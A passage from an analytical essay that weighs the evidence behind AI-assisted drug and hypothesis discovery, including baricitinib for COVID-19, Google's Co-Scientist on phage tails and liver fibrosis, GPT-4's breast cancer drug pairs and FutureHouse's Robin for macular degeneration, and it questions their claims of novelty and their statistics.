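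They also made most of the important choices themselves. They decided to look for an approved drug, to pursue the small cluster around AAK1 and to bring in inflammation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the search involved "considerable guidance" from human intuition and knowledge. The text search probably contributed most in step 2, by bringing AAK1 to their attention. A pharmacologist could then have used the same databases, without a knowledge graph, to find the approved drugs that block it.

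### Three large trials

| Trial | Patients | Other treatment in both groups | Deaths within 28 days with baricitinib | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Remdesivir, an antiviral drug | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Usual care, including steroids for 79% | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Usual care, including steroids for 95% | 12.4% | 13.6% |

All three trials assigned hospital patients at random. ACTT-2 mainly measured recovery time, and the median fell from eight days to seven. *Janus Kinase Inhibitors and Coronavirus Disease (COVID)-19* reports a much larger gain, from 18 days to 10, among patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask. Smith and colleagues, who worked for BenevolentAI, also say the trial showed a 35% reduction in deaths, but it was too small to establish this. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 61% reduction to a 9%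 increase.

The most striking result came from COV-BARRIER, where 62 of the 764 patients on baricitinib died, compared with 100 of the 761 on placebo, or about one fewer death for every 20 patients treated. But the trial's main outcome was the share of patients who died or worsened enough to need high-flow oxygen or ventilation. That share was 27.8% with baricitinib and 30.5% with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

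RECOVERY was by far the largest of the three trials. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) reported that baricitinib reduced deaths by 13% (95% confidence interval 1% to 23%), or about one fewer death for every 80 patients treated. Doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, but this is unlikely to have biased a count of deaths. The benefit was much smaller than in COV-BARRIER, perhaps partly because nearly all the patients were already taking steroids, and partly because striking results from smaller trials tend to shrink in larger ones. When Abani and colleagues combined all the trials of JAK inhibitors for COVID-19, with nearly 12,000 patients, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 20%.

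This is much stronger evidence than for any earlier hypothesis in literature-based discovery. The Albany trial of fish oil had 32 patients.

### The effect that the trials support

The trials show that baricitinib helps, but they were not designed to show why. Its effect on inflammation was already well established in arthritis. BenevolentAI's more original idea was that the drug would also act against the virus, and this has some laboratory support. *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence-predicted testing in COVID-19 patients* (2020) confirms that the drug binds AAK1 and two related enzymes, and reports that it reduced infection in small clumps of human liver cells. Virus levels also fell quickly in a few patients who took the drug, but they fall in most people who recover, and there was no comparison group.

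The virus mainly infects the airways and lungs, and it may not need endocytosis there. Markus Hoffmann and colleagues reported in 2020 that chloroquine, which disrupts this route, blocked infection in monkey kidney cells but not in human lung cells. Timothy Hoang and colleagues tested baricitinib in infected macaques and reported in 2021 that it greatly reduced inflammation in the lungs but did not reduce the amount of virus. They used only eight animals, so they could have missed a small effect.

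Trials of other JAK inhibitors give a rough test of whether baricitinib worked mainly by keeping the virus out of cells. Stebbing and colleagues had pointed out that one of them, tofacitinib, does not detectably block AAK1, so it should have done little if that was the main mechanism. But in a Brazilian trial of 289 hospital patients, 18% of those on tofacitinib died or had respiratory failure, compared with 29% on placebo. Ruxolitinib showed no benefit in a trial of 432 patients, but this is weak evidence that blocking JAKs is not enough, because the trial used a low dose and its patients were mostly less ill.

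Smith and colleagues defend the antiviral effect with a different comparison. In the ACTT-4 trial, all patients took remdesivir, and baricitinib did no better than the steroid dexamethasone. In COV-BARRIER, where few patients took remdesivir, baricitinib reduced deaths even though most patients were on steroids. Smith and colleagues speculate that baricitinib's antiviral effect explains the benefit in COV-BARRIER, and that remdesivir made this effect unnecessary in ACTT-4.

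A simpler explanation is that two drugs against inflammation may work better than one. Patients in ACTT-4 took baricitinib instead of a steroid, while most of those in COV-BARRIER took both. In the RECOVERY trial, tocilizumab, which blocks a single inflammatory signal and is not an antiviral, had already reduced deaths in patients who were mostly taking steroids.

Baricitinib therefore probably works by reducing inflammation, with at most a small effect on the virus. As with fish oil, the treatment can succeed even if part of the reasoning that led to it is wrong. This weakens the case for the method a little, because the text search contributed most to the antiviral idea, while the anti-inflammatory idea, which seems to be right, required only knowing that JAK inhibitors reduce inflammation.

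### Whether doctors would have tried it anyway

Doctors would probably have tried some JAK inhibitor even without the *Lancet* letter. A small trial of ruxolitinib in Wuhan began enrolling patients on 9 February 2020, within days of the letter and presumably after some weeks of planning. The RECOVERY trial (2021) cited baricitinib's effect on inflammatory signals, genetic evidence about a related kinase and the results of ACTT-2 as reasons for its interest in the drug.

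BenevolentAI's proposal did have an influence. Smith and colleagues write that it partly prompted several early studies of baricitinib in patients, the first of which began in Italy within weeks. Doctors had a serious reason to hesitate, because JAKs help pass on the signals of interferon, one of the body's own defences against viruses. A published argument that the drug might also block the virus could have made them more willing to take the risk, even if the argument was mostly wrong. The proposal may have brought the large trials forward by weeks or months, but nobody can say how many. Its influence is still clearer than that of the fish oil proposal.

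### BenevolentAI's other candidates

The company normally uses its graph to find targets for new drugs, with less impressive results. Its most advanced in-house drug was BEN-2293, an ointment for atopic dermatitis (eczema). It blocks the Trk receptors, through which nerve growth factors act, and the company expected it to relieve both itching and inflammation. In April 2023 BenevolentAI announced that the ointment had proved safe in a phase 2a trial but had not relieved either symptom better than a placebo. The following month the company said it would cut about half of its staff.

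Developing a new drug is harder than finding another use for an old one. Baricitinib had already passed years of safety tests, and doctors knew that it reduced inflammation. BEN-2293 may have failed because the Trk receptors were the wrong target, or because too little of the drug got through the skin. Another of the company's drugs, BEN-8744 for ulcerative colitis, passed a first safety test in healthy volunteers in 2024, but that does not show whether it helps patients.

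Baricitinib succeeded in efficacy trials and BEN-2293 failed. Even if these two drugs were a random sample of the company's proposals, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 1% to 99%.

Baricitinib is also famous because it worked. In 2020, Xiangxiang Zeng and colleagues built another knowledge graph and used it to pick out 41 approved drugs as possible treatments for COVID-19. Smith and colleagues note that the steroids on that list helped patients somewhat and that hydroxychloroquine generally did not, and they knew of no randomised trials of the rest. Many other groups published lists that year. With so many drugs listed, a few were likely to work even if the methods used to choose them were poor.

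## Phage tails and liver fibrosis in Google's Co-Scientist

People made most of the important choices in the search that led to baricitinib. Co-Scientist, which Google announced in February 2025, leaves more of them to language models that write, criticise and rank hypotheses and suggest experiments. It is best known for two tests. Microbiologists at Imperial College London gave it a question they had answered in the laboratory but not yet published, and its first suggestion largely matched their answer. At Stanford University, the geneticist Gary Peltz tested its three suggestions for treating liver fibrosis, and two of his own, on human cells. Two of Co-Scientist's suggestions worked, and neither of Peltz's did.

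Much of the answer was already in print in both cases. The Imperial team had described part of the mechanism in a 2023 paper and gave that paper to the system. Other researchers had tested the successful kinds of liver drug in animals.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist consists of several agents built on Google's Gemini model. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes what each of them does:

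1. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and can add ideas or documents.
2. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. Another groups similar ones, so that the search stays varied.
3. A reviewing agent criticises each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time, using simulated debates, and picks the winners.
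5. Another agent combines and rewrites the best hypotheses, which go back into the competition.
6. A final agent draws lessons from the debates for the other agents and writes up the result.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard version, the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means an expected win about 76% of the time. After each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected.

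A high rating therefore means that a language model tends to prefer a hypothesis to the others in the pool, and one hypothesis will come first even if all of them are wrong. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, report that higher-rated answers were more often correct on a set of difficult science questions, but those questions had known answers. They also tried the system on 15 open problems chosen by seven experts. Given enough computing time, it rated its own answers above the experts' best guesses. The experts compared its output with other models' output on 11 of the problems and preferred Co-Scientist's. That is better evidence, but as with BioDisco, the experts were judging untested hypotheses.

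Most of the computing time goes into checking claims against papers and databases. This should catch many invented facts.

### Heads without tails

The Imperial question was about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most tails fit only one species, or a few strains of it. Some stretches of bacterial DNA lie dormant until a phage becomes active, then use the phage's parts to carry copies of themselves to other cells.

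José Penadés and Tiago Costa, who led the Imperial work, were studying a family of these elements called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), which make their own heads but no tails. O'Hare reports in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* that cf-PICIs occur in more than 200 species of bacteria. The team wanted to know how they had spread so widely.

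In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés and Costa describe how they found this out. For years they had assumed that only complete particles, with a head and a tail, come out of a burst cell. In one bacterium, *Klebsiella*, they saw the element copy itself and fill heads with DNA, but it never reached other cells. They blamed the receiving bacteria and tried many different strains. Then a student deleted the dormant phages in the *E. coli* chromosome one at a time. Deleting one of them stopped the element from spreading, although the cell still made the element's heads. Perhaps one phage activated the element and a different one supplied the tail.

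The team then quickly found that the heads leave the cell without tails and attach to loose tails outside it. The tails can come from different phages and determine which species the particle can enter.

### The system's answer

Costa had first tried Co-Scientist on a question about conjugation, in which bacteria pass DNA to each other by direct contact. It produced five hypotheses that looked good but would have taken months to test. Penadés suggested trying a question whose answer they already knew.

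According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the system returned five ranked hypotheses within two days, and Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to check that it had not had access to his computer. The top hypothesis was that cf-PICIs spread between species by using the tails of different phages. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues write in the abstract of *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025) that this "matched our experimentally confirmed mechanism".

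Co-Scientist matched the main point, but not the whole mechanism. It did not propose that the heads leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside, the idea that had held the team up for years. When the researchers asked in a second round how the particles would form, Penadés thought the reply was "crap". The system did correctly suggest looking at two proteins that join the head to the tail, which the team already knew were important. It also listed about 15 relevant papers for the tail hypothesis, all of them real, so a reader could check the reasoning as Swanson's readers could check his.

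### What the 2023 paper left to infer

The Imperial team had not published its result and kept it secret while preparing a patent, so the answer couldn't have leaked to Co-Scientist through its training data or the web. But the prompt could still have contained a strong hint, because people who knew the answer chose what to include. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the researchers supplied the question, an introduction and a list of references.

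They included their own 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, which reported that cf-PICIs make their own heads and take tails from phages. At the time, the team thought the tails had to come from a phage infecting the same cell.

Other parts of the answer were much older. Phage biologists had known for decades that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect. They had also made working particles by combining heads from one mutant phage with tails from another. The remaining step was to infer that if cf-PICIs take their tails from phages, and the tail determines the host, then an element found in many species may be using many kinds of tail. This is close to Swanson's ABC model, with the tail as the linking term, except that someone had already placed the two premises side by side.

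Critics therefore see little discovery in the result. They argue that the 2023 paper contained nearly everything, and that the system may have succeeded only because it happened to overlook the supposed restriction to phages in the same cell. Such an oversight would be harmful in cases where the restriction was real.

Penadés accepts that the pieces were all published and describes the system's work as "connecting the dots". He thinks this is still valuable, because he and his colleagues had the same pieces and didn't connect them. They knew too much about how phages normally behave. He says every phage biologist will find the answer obvious once someone states it.

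The best evidence for the team's view is that it gave the same material to other models, including versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, and none proposed the right mechanism. One suggested that cf-PICIs use a single tail that can enter several species, which is sensible but wrong. If the 2023 paper had made the answer obvious, at least one of them should have found it. But these models may have been poor at the task. After the Imperial result appeared online, at least one model found the preprint and still gave a wrong answer. One question is also a weak basis for ranking systems, particularly when the judges already know the right answer.

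The inference was correct and not trivial, but it took few steps. The common comparison between the system's two days and the team's decade is unfair, because the system started from a paper that had taken the team most of that decade to produce. After publishing that paper, the team worked out the rest in less than two years, including the experiments. Google DeepMind writes that the system's insight would have saved the team years. It might have done so if it had come before 2023, but the system would then have had to work without the most useful paper.

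One of Co-Scientist's lower-ranked hypotheses may have been more original. It proposed that cf-PICIs also spread by conjugation, without phages. Costa, an expert on conjugation, had never considered this possibility, and neither had Eduardo Rocha of the Pasteur Institute, who studies both conjugation and such elements. Penadés said his group had begun to test the idea. If it is right, it will be better evidence for Co-Scientist than the tail hypothesis, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

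### A second unpublished answer

Penadés also described a second test of the same kind, which Co-Scientist failed. His group had an unpublished paper about plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. A phage will pack a plasmid into its head and carry it to another cell if the plasmid has a certain short sequence, but plasmids rarely do. The group's explanation was that a plasmid does better if it doesn't move too much. Co-Scientist instead treated plasmids as selfish elements that spread whenever they can, and looked for something that was stopping them. Penadés said its hypotheses were "pretty cool, but they were wrong".

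He attributed the first result to the system's lack of bias and the second to bias in the literature, where most papers treat such elements as selfish. Both explanations can be right, because a system that learns from papers may repeat the mistaken assumptions specialists have written down but avoid the ones they haven't. Specialists have written many times that plasmids are selfish, while their belief that phages leave a cell complete was largely a habit of thought.

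The successful test became a paper in *Cell*, and the unsuccessful one came up near the end of a podcast. Nobody outside the project knows how many other questions the researchers tried. To measure how often such a system is right, someone would have to collect finished but unpublished results from many laboratories, have a person who did not know the answers write the questions, and report every outcome.

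Mathematicians did something similar in February 2026, when they set ten research problems for AI systems and kept the solutions unpublished. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, which was the best result. Ten problems is also a small sample, but the organisers fixed the number in advance.

Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's first report on Co-Scientist was "more of a showcase paper" and that scientists would have to work with Google to repeat it. Google began offering the system to individual researchers in 2026, but they can't usefully repeat the phage test because the answer has been online since 2025 and newer models may have learned it in training.

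### Five targets for liver fibrosis

In liver fibrosis, scar tissue builds up after long-term damage from a virus, alcohol or excess fat. Few treatments exist apart from removing the cause. Peltz's laboratory grows small clumps of human liver cells, called organoids, from stem cells. When the researchers add TGFβ, a signalling protein that promotes scarring, the organoids produce thick fibres of collagen. The cells that make collagen also glow, so the researchers can measure how much a drug reduces the scarring.

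In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about epigenomic changes (chemical changes that affect how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence). Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein, and Peltz chose two others for comparison.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Effect on scarring in the organoids |
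|---|---|---|---|
| Histone deacetylases (HDACs) | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Reduced |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762 and ZEN-3694 | Reduced by all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | Not reduced; toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | Not reduced |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | Not reduced |

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes this as a comparison of three drugs chosen by the system with two chosen by Peltz. Strictly speaking, the system chose three targets and Peltz chose two. The researchers tested five drugs for the system's targets and one for each of Peltz's.

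Two successes out of three against none out of two is almost no evidence that the system chooses better than a person. If two of the five targets work, both will be among the system's three 30% of the time by chance. Even three out of three against none out of two would happen by chance one time in ten. The p53 study used 26 kinases from the top and bottom of its ranking, and no result with five targets could have been as convincing.

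Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery that took humans a decade*, reports that Peltz picked targets with more published support. EZH2 inhibitors had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment, and SMARCA2/4 interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers. His picks test one rule for choosing targets, applied by one person, and other specialists might have chosen differently. Guan and colleagues also describe his picks as two "other" targets, so he seems to have chosen from those the system had not picked. If so, he could not have picked HDACs or BRD4 even if he thought them the most promising.

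The failure of his drugs also did not rule out his targets. PFI-3 blocks only one part of SMARCA2/4 and leaves its enzyme activity intact. In 2015, Bhavatarini Vangamudi and colleagues found that PFI-3 did not stop the growth of cancer cells that depend on SMARCA2. Another drug might have given a different result in the organoids.

Peltz had also narrowed the system's search. He told Dolan that he wrote a single, carefully prepared prompt that specified epigenomic effects and the use of his organoids. The first epigenomic drugs to reach patients block HDACs or DNA methyltransferases, the family that includes DNMT1. A specialist who was asked for three epigenomic targets might well have named HDACs and DNMT1.

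### Earlier papers on the same drugs

When Google announced the results in February 2025, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said that the drugs were "all well established to be antifibrotic", as Futurism reported. He was mostly right about the targets. In 1999, Toshiro Niki and colleagues used another HDAC inhibitor to stop rat liver cells from turning into cells that make scar tissue. In 2015, Ning Ding and colleagues reported in *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis* that the BRD4 inhibitor JQ1 protected mice from fibrosis and helped to reverse it. Guan and colleagues tested JQ1 and two other BRD4 inhibitors ten years later.

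The case of vorinostat is less clear. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it for liver fibrosis, but in the next sentence they cite three earlier studies. One found that it suppressed the activation of scar-forming cells in a dish, and the other two reported less liver injury or less fibrosis in rodents. Peltz told Dolan that, among more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, he had found seven that also mentioned vorinostat, and that only two of those directly investigated the drug for this purpose. With two or three earlier papers, the idea was far from "well established", but it did have prior art.

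As with curcumin, the earlier research ranked higher on the scale of confirmation because it had already used animals. The Stanford experiment added evidence from human cells, which is useful because drugs for fibrosis often work in rodents but fail in people. It also suggests that a system like Co-Scientist could help by picking out a neglected drug that deserves another test, even if it proposes nothing new. Swanson did much the same when he drew attention to Vosgerau's forgotten paper on magnesium.

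### What the organoids leave open

Google's first account of the experiment was more favourable than the final one. In February 2025, Gottweis and Natarajan wrote that all the treatments Co-Scientist suggested showed promising activity, but the published study reports that the DNMT1 inhibitor failed.

The most quoted figure is that vorinostat blocked 91% of what Google DeepMind calls a "damage response". In the May 2025 preprint *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Inchai and colleagues measured changes in chromatin, the packaging that makes genes more or less accessible. TGFβ changed the chromatin of 636 genes, and with vorinostat only 55 still differed from normal. This doesn't mean 91% less scarring. Vorinostat is an HDAC inhibitor, and these drugs act directly on chromatin, so a large effect on it is not very surprising. Two of the older drugs in the study,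 which block the TGFβ receptor and a protein called p38, reduced the changes even more.

The researchers also added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether a drug prevents scarring, but patients usually have scar tissue by the time a doctor finds the disease. The organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. This limits what both the good and bad results show about patients. For example, a drug that works partly through immune cells could fail in the organoids and still help a patient.

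Google's collaborators obtained a similar result for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, when drugs suggested by Co-Scientist slowed cancer cells in a dish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such experiments support only the claim that, with expert guidance, the system produced candidates that cell tests supported. The same limit seems to apply to the liver study.

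Peltz told Dolan that his laboratory was testing whether vorinostat can reduce existing fibrosis, and that he was talking to drug companies about testing it as a treatment. Doctors already know the drug's side effects from cancer patients, and it is not known to damage the liver. But it often lowers platelet counts, which are already low in many people with advanced liver disease, and these patients might have to take it for years.

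## Drugs chosen by GPT-4 and Robin and tested on cells

The liver fibrosis experiment tested a single batch of suggestions from a language model. Two other groups gave the results of their first experiments back to the model and asked for more drugs, so we can try to separate what came from reading from what came from the new data. One group, led by the computer scientist Ross King, asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs against breast cancer cells. The other, at the research organisation FutureHouse in San Francisco, built a system called Robin and used it to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

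Both groups found drugs that affected cells in a dish. But the effects in the breast cancer study were hardly larger than the noise, and Robin's best-known find was a close relative of a drug already known to have the same effect.

### Twelve pairs of everyday drugs

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for new pairs of drugs that would harm MCF7, a line of breast cancer cells, but spare MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. Ideally, the two drugs would reinforce each other. At least one had to be a non-cancer drug, and both had to be affordable, easy to obtain and preferably approved in the United States.

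GPT-4 proposed twelve pairs from what it had learned in training. None included a cancer drug, although the prompt allowed one per pair. For example, it combined the cholesterol drug simvastatin with disulfiram, which doctors prescribe for alcoholism, and the antifungal itraconazole with atenolol, which lowers blood pressure. The researchers also had GPT-4 choose the controls: two pairs of standard breast cancer drugs and two pairs that should be harmless. They later wrote that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves.

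They scored each pair by how much it improved on the better of its two drugs:

score = effect of the pair − effect of the better drug alone,

where the effect is the percentage by which a treatment reduces the number of living cells, and the score is an average over many combinations of doses.

| Pair | Role | Score in first screen | Score in second screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole + atenolol | First proposals | 4.83 | Not tested |
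| Simvastatin + disulfiram | First proposals | 3.29 | 4.75 |
| Dipyridamole + mebendazole | First proposals | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| Furosemide + mebendazole | First proposals | 0.72 | Not tested |
| Disulfiram + hydroxychloroquine | First proposals | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Seven other pairs | First proposals | −4.84 to −1.36 | Not tested |
| Doxorubicin + cyclophosphamide | Positive control | 1.02 | Not tested |
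| Fulvestrant + palbociclib | Positive control | −2.59 | Not tested |
| Allopurinol + omeprazole | Negative control | −3.85 | Not tested |
| Diphenhydramine + cetirizine | Negative control | −9.25 | Not tested |
| Disulfiram + fulvestrant | Proposed after feedback | | 1.81 |
| Disulfiram + quinacrine | Proposed after feedback | | 1.53 |
| Mebendazole + quinacrine | Proposed after feedback | | 0.56 |
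| Disulfiram + mebendazole | Proposed after feedback | | −2.49 |

The study's main result is that three of the twelve drug pairs scored above both positive controls, but the controls were easy to beat. One control combined doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide, which does little in a dish because the liver has to convert it into its active form. Cyclophosphamide had no significant effect on its own in this experiment, so adding it to doxorubicin could hardly improve on doxorubicin alone. The other control, fulvestrant with palbociclib, is a standard treatment for some advanced breast cancers, yet it scored below zero. The test ranked it below a blood pressure drug combined with an antifungal, so the scores are a poor guide to what would help patients.

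The scores are also small. The makers of SynergyFinder, the software that calculated them, suggest treating scores between −10 and 10 as probably additive. No pair's average reached 10 in either screen, although simvastatin with disulfiram reached it in its most favourable range of doses. Even a score above 10 would be weak evidence of a special interaction. If one drug kills 40% of the cells and another, acting independently, kills 25%, the two together will kill 55%, which is 15 points more than the first drug alone.

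Some of the differences are probably noise. Neither diphenhydramine nor cetirizine, both antihistamines, had a significant effect on the cancer cells, but the pair scored −9.25. Disulfiram with hydroxychloroquine at first scored 3.51 points higher in the cancer cells than in the normal ones, but 1.86 points lower on retesting. Simvastatin with disulfiram is the most convincing pair because its score held up on retesting. The researchers did not retest the top pair, itraconazole with atenolol.

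### Where the pairs came from

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues searched the cancer literature for the twelve pairs, found none, and concluded that the pairs were new. Most drug pairs would pass this test, since a thousand approved drugs make about half a million pairs and researchers have published on very few of them. As with Swanson's random substances and diseases, most pairs have no papers because nobody had a reason to write one.

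The individual drugs were less surprising, since laboratories had already tested several of them on MCF7 cells. Disulfiram, which is in four of the twelve pairs and was the most toxic of the proposed drugs to the cancer cells, has interested cancer researchers for years. In 2017 Zdenek Skrott and colleagues reported that Danish cancer patients who kept taking it were less likely to die of their cancer than those who stopped. GPT-4 seems mainly to have paired drugs that papers had already connected with cancer. The study had no random pairs of similar drugs for comparison, so we can't tell whether GPT-4's choice of which drugs to pair added anything.

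Some of GPT-4's explanations were wrong. It wrote that itraconazole would damage the cancer cells' membranes, but the drug does this in fungi by blocking production of ergosterol, which human cells don't make. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, it correctly answered that they don't. It also wrote that cimetidine would help by reducing stomach acid and acarbose by depriving cells of glucose. But cimetidine acts on the stomach lining and acarbose slows digestion in the gut, so neither effect could occur in a dish of breast cells. The highest-scoring pair was one of the two with the mistaken explanation about membranes, so GPT-4's reasoning gave little guidance about which pairs would do well.

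### The second round

The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs, this time allowing drugs from the positive controls. It proposed four, mostly combining drugs that had been toxic to the cancer cells or had harmed them more than they harmed the normal cells.

Three of the four second-round pairs had positive scores. The paper's abstract reports this alongside the three successes out of twelve in the first round, but first-round pairs had to beat the positive controls to count as successes, while second-round pairs only had to score above zero. By that easier standard, five of the first twelve succeeded. The improvement from five in twelve to three in four could easily be luck, since one at least that large would arise by chance about 28% of the time. None of the new pairs scored as high as the best three from the first round, so there is no good evidence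 that GPT-4 learned much from the results.

When the researchers asked for a third set, GPT-4 suggested quinacrine with celecoxib, a pair that had already done poorly in the first round of tests.

### Robin's reading on macular degeneration

In dry age-related macular degeneration, the centre of the retina slowly breaks down. Part of the damage is in the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells (phagocytosis) and digests them.

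FutureHouse built Robin from three agents. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses experimental data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe what happened after they gave it the name of the disease:

1. Robin wrote questions about the disease, and Crow answered them from the literature. From 151 papers, Robin drew up ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease and a way to study each one in cells.
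2. A language model compared these two at a time. The winner was a plan to treat the disease by making RPE cells swallow more debris.
3. Crow reviewed about 400 papers, and Robin proposed 30 existing drugs that might have this effect.
4. Falcon wrote a report on each drug, and the language model ranked them in another tournament.
5. The researchers tested the highest-ranked drugs on cells, and Finch analysed the results.

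Everything before step 5 came from reading. Ghareeb and colleagues report testing five candidates first: the diabetes drug exendin-4, the multiple sclerosis drug fingolimod, the protein MFGE8, the laboratory compound Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as ten. The preprint's list of drugs supports ten, because its 21 substances make 20 candidates (two were used together) and the second round also tested ten.

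Y-27632 made the cells swallow more. It blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the fibres that give a cell its shape. Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin chose it and found that its search had returned a paper describing how Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in human donor RPE cells that are bad at it. The first success was therefore closer to repeating a known result in other cells than to finding a new one.

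### Ripasudil and the first data

Robin next suggested measuring which genes Y-27632 turns up or down. Finch found that activity of the gene for ABCA1, a protein that pumps fats out of cells, had tripled. No one could have learned this number by reading. The researchers do not yet know whether the drug itself causes the change or whether any large increase in phagocytosis would.

Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs. The researchers tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that Japan approved in 2014 for glaucoma. The feedback helped by showing which of the first candidates was worth following up. If each had started with one chance in ten of working, then after Y-27632 worked, another drug that blocks the same enzyme might have had a better than even chance. But the step from Y-27632 to ripasudil was small, and a pharmacologist with the same result would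 probably have thought of it quickly. The information that ripasudil is a ROCK inhibitor already used in the eye also came from reading.

The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist analysing the same data got 1.75-fold. The scientist also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that correction as minimal, so it does not seem to explain the gap. They used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, so ripasudil's apparent advantage over Y-27632 may partly reflect its higher concentration. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need several doses.

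Rodriques and colleagues describe the intellectual work as "entirely AI-driven", which overstates the AI's role. The researchers told Finch in detail how to select the cells and which statistical test to consider. Experts' preferences shaped the instructions for the ranking model, and people decided which of the proposed drugs to test. They also replaced the material Robin had suggested for the cells to swallow.

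Neither the GPT-4 study nor the Robin study isolates the value of feedback. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same system to choose a second batch of drugs twice, once with the results from the first batch and once without, and test both selections without knowing which was which.

### Earlier work on ROCK inhibitors

In the abstract of the Robin preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues state that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Later they make the narrower claim that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for this disease because of their effect on phagocytosis.

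The earlier papers they cite came very close. In 2015 Karolien Hollanders and colleagues tested a ROCK inhibitor in an animal model of wet macular degeneration, the form in which new blood vessels leak into the retina. In 2018 George Inana and colleagues reported that RPE cells from patients with macular degeneration are worse at phagocytosis and that cells from umbilical tissue can restore it. Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann reported in 2021 that blocking ROCK restores phagocytosis in RPE cells that lack an important receptor for it. The paper on donor cells that Robin's search had returned was a 2023 review of phagocytosis in macular degeneration by Zhibo Si and colleagues.

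This is an ABC argument with ROCK inhibitors as A, phagocytosis as B and dry macular degeneration as C. Both links had been published, and Si and colleagues had discussed them in the same review. If nobody had stated the conclusion, the proposal was new by Swanson's rule, but specialists in RPE cells already had the information they needed to draw it. Kostoff would also have wanted a patent search, and Ghareeb and colleagues don't describe one.

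Robin's suggestions for ten other diseases are another reason to check its claims of novelty. Its top choice for glaucoma was netarsudil, which US regulators had approved for glaucoma in 2017, and its third was ripasudil. For the liver disease non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, its top choice was resmetirom, which US doctors could already prescribe for that disease. Its top choice for pulmonary fibrosis, pamrevlumab, had failed in a large trial in 2023. Robin's instructions call for new treatments, but they also require the ranking model to give the most weight to existing evidence, preferably from patients. That rule favors drugs already tried for the disease.

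### KL001 and the body clock

FutureHouse made a different claim of novelty on 19 May 2026, when the work appeared in *Nature*. Rodriques and colleagues wrote in an update that Robin had also proposed using KL001, an experimental drug, to increase phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm. They said that nobody had given KL001 to people or suggested it for macular degeneration, and that, to their knowledge, the mechanism was also new. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) repeats the claim in almost the same words. Both announcements also mention tests in RPE cells grown from human stem cells, but neither gives the size of any effect.

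KL001 was already on the 2025 preprint's list of drugs, though the preprint doesn't discuss it. In 2012 Tsuyoshi Hirota and colleagues reported that KL001 acts on cryptochromes, proteins that help run the body clock. The link between the clock and phagocytosis dates from 1976, when Matthew LaVail reported that the light-sensing cells of rats shed their worn-out tips in a burst soon after the lights come on, and the RPE swallows them.

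If the claim holds up, KL001 would be a better example of literature-based discovery than ripasudil, because it connects two lines of research that were less closely related. The proposal doesn't follow automatically from the older papers, because KL001 changes the rhythm, and the morning burst could depend on the rhythm's timing in a way that a constant dose would disturb. It is also unclear whether Robin proposed KL001 before or after the first data, and therefore whether the idea came from reading or from feedback.

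### What a result in cells establishes

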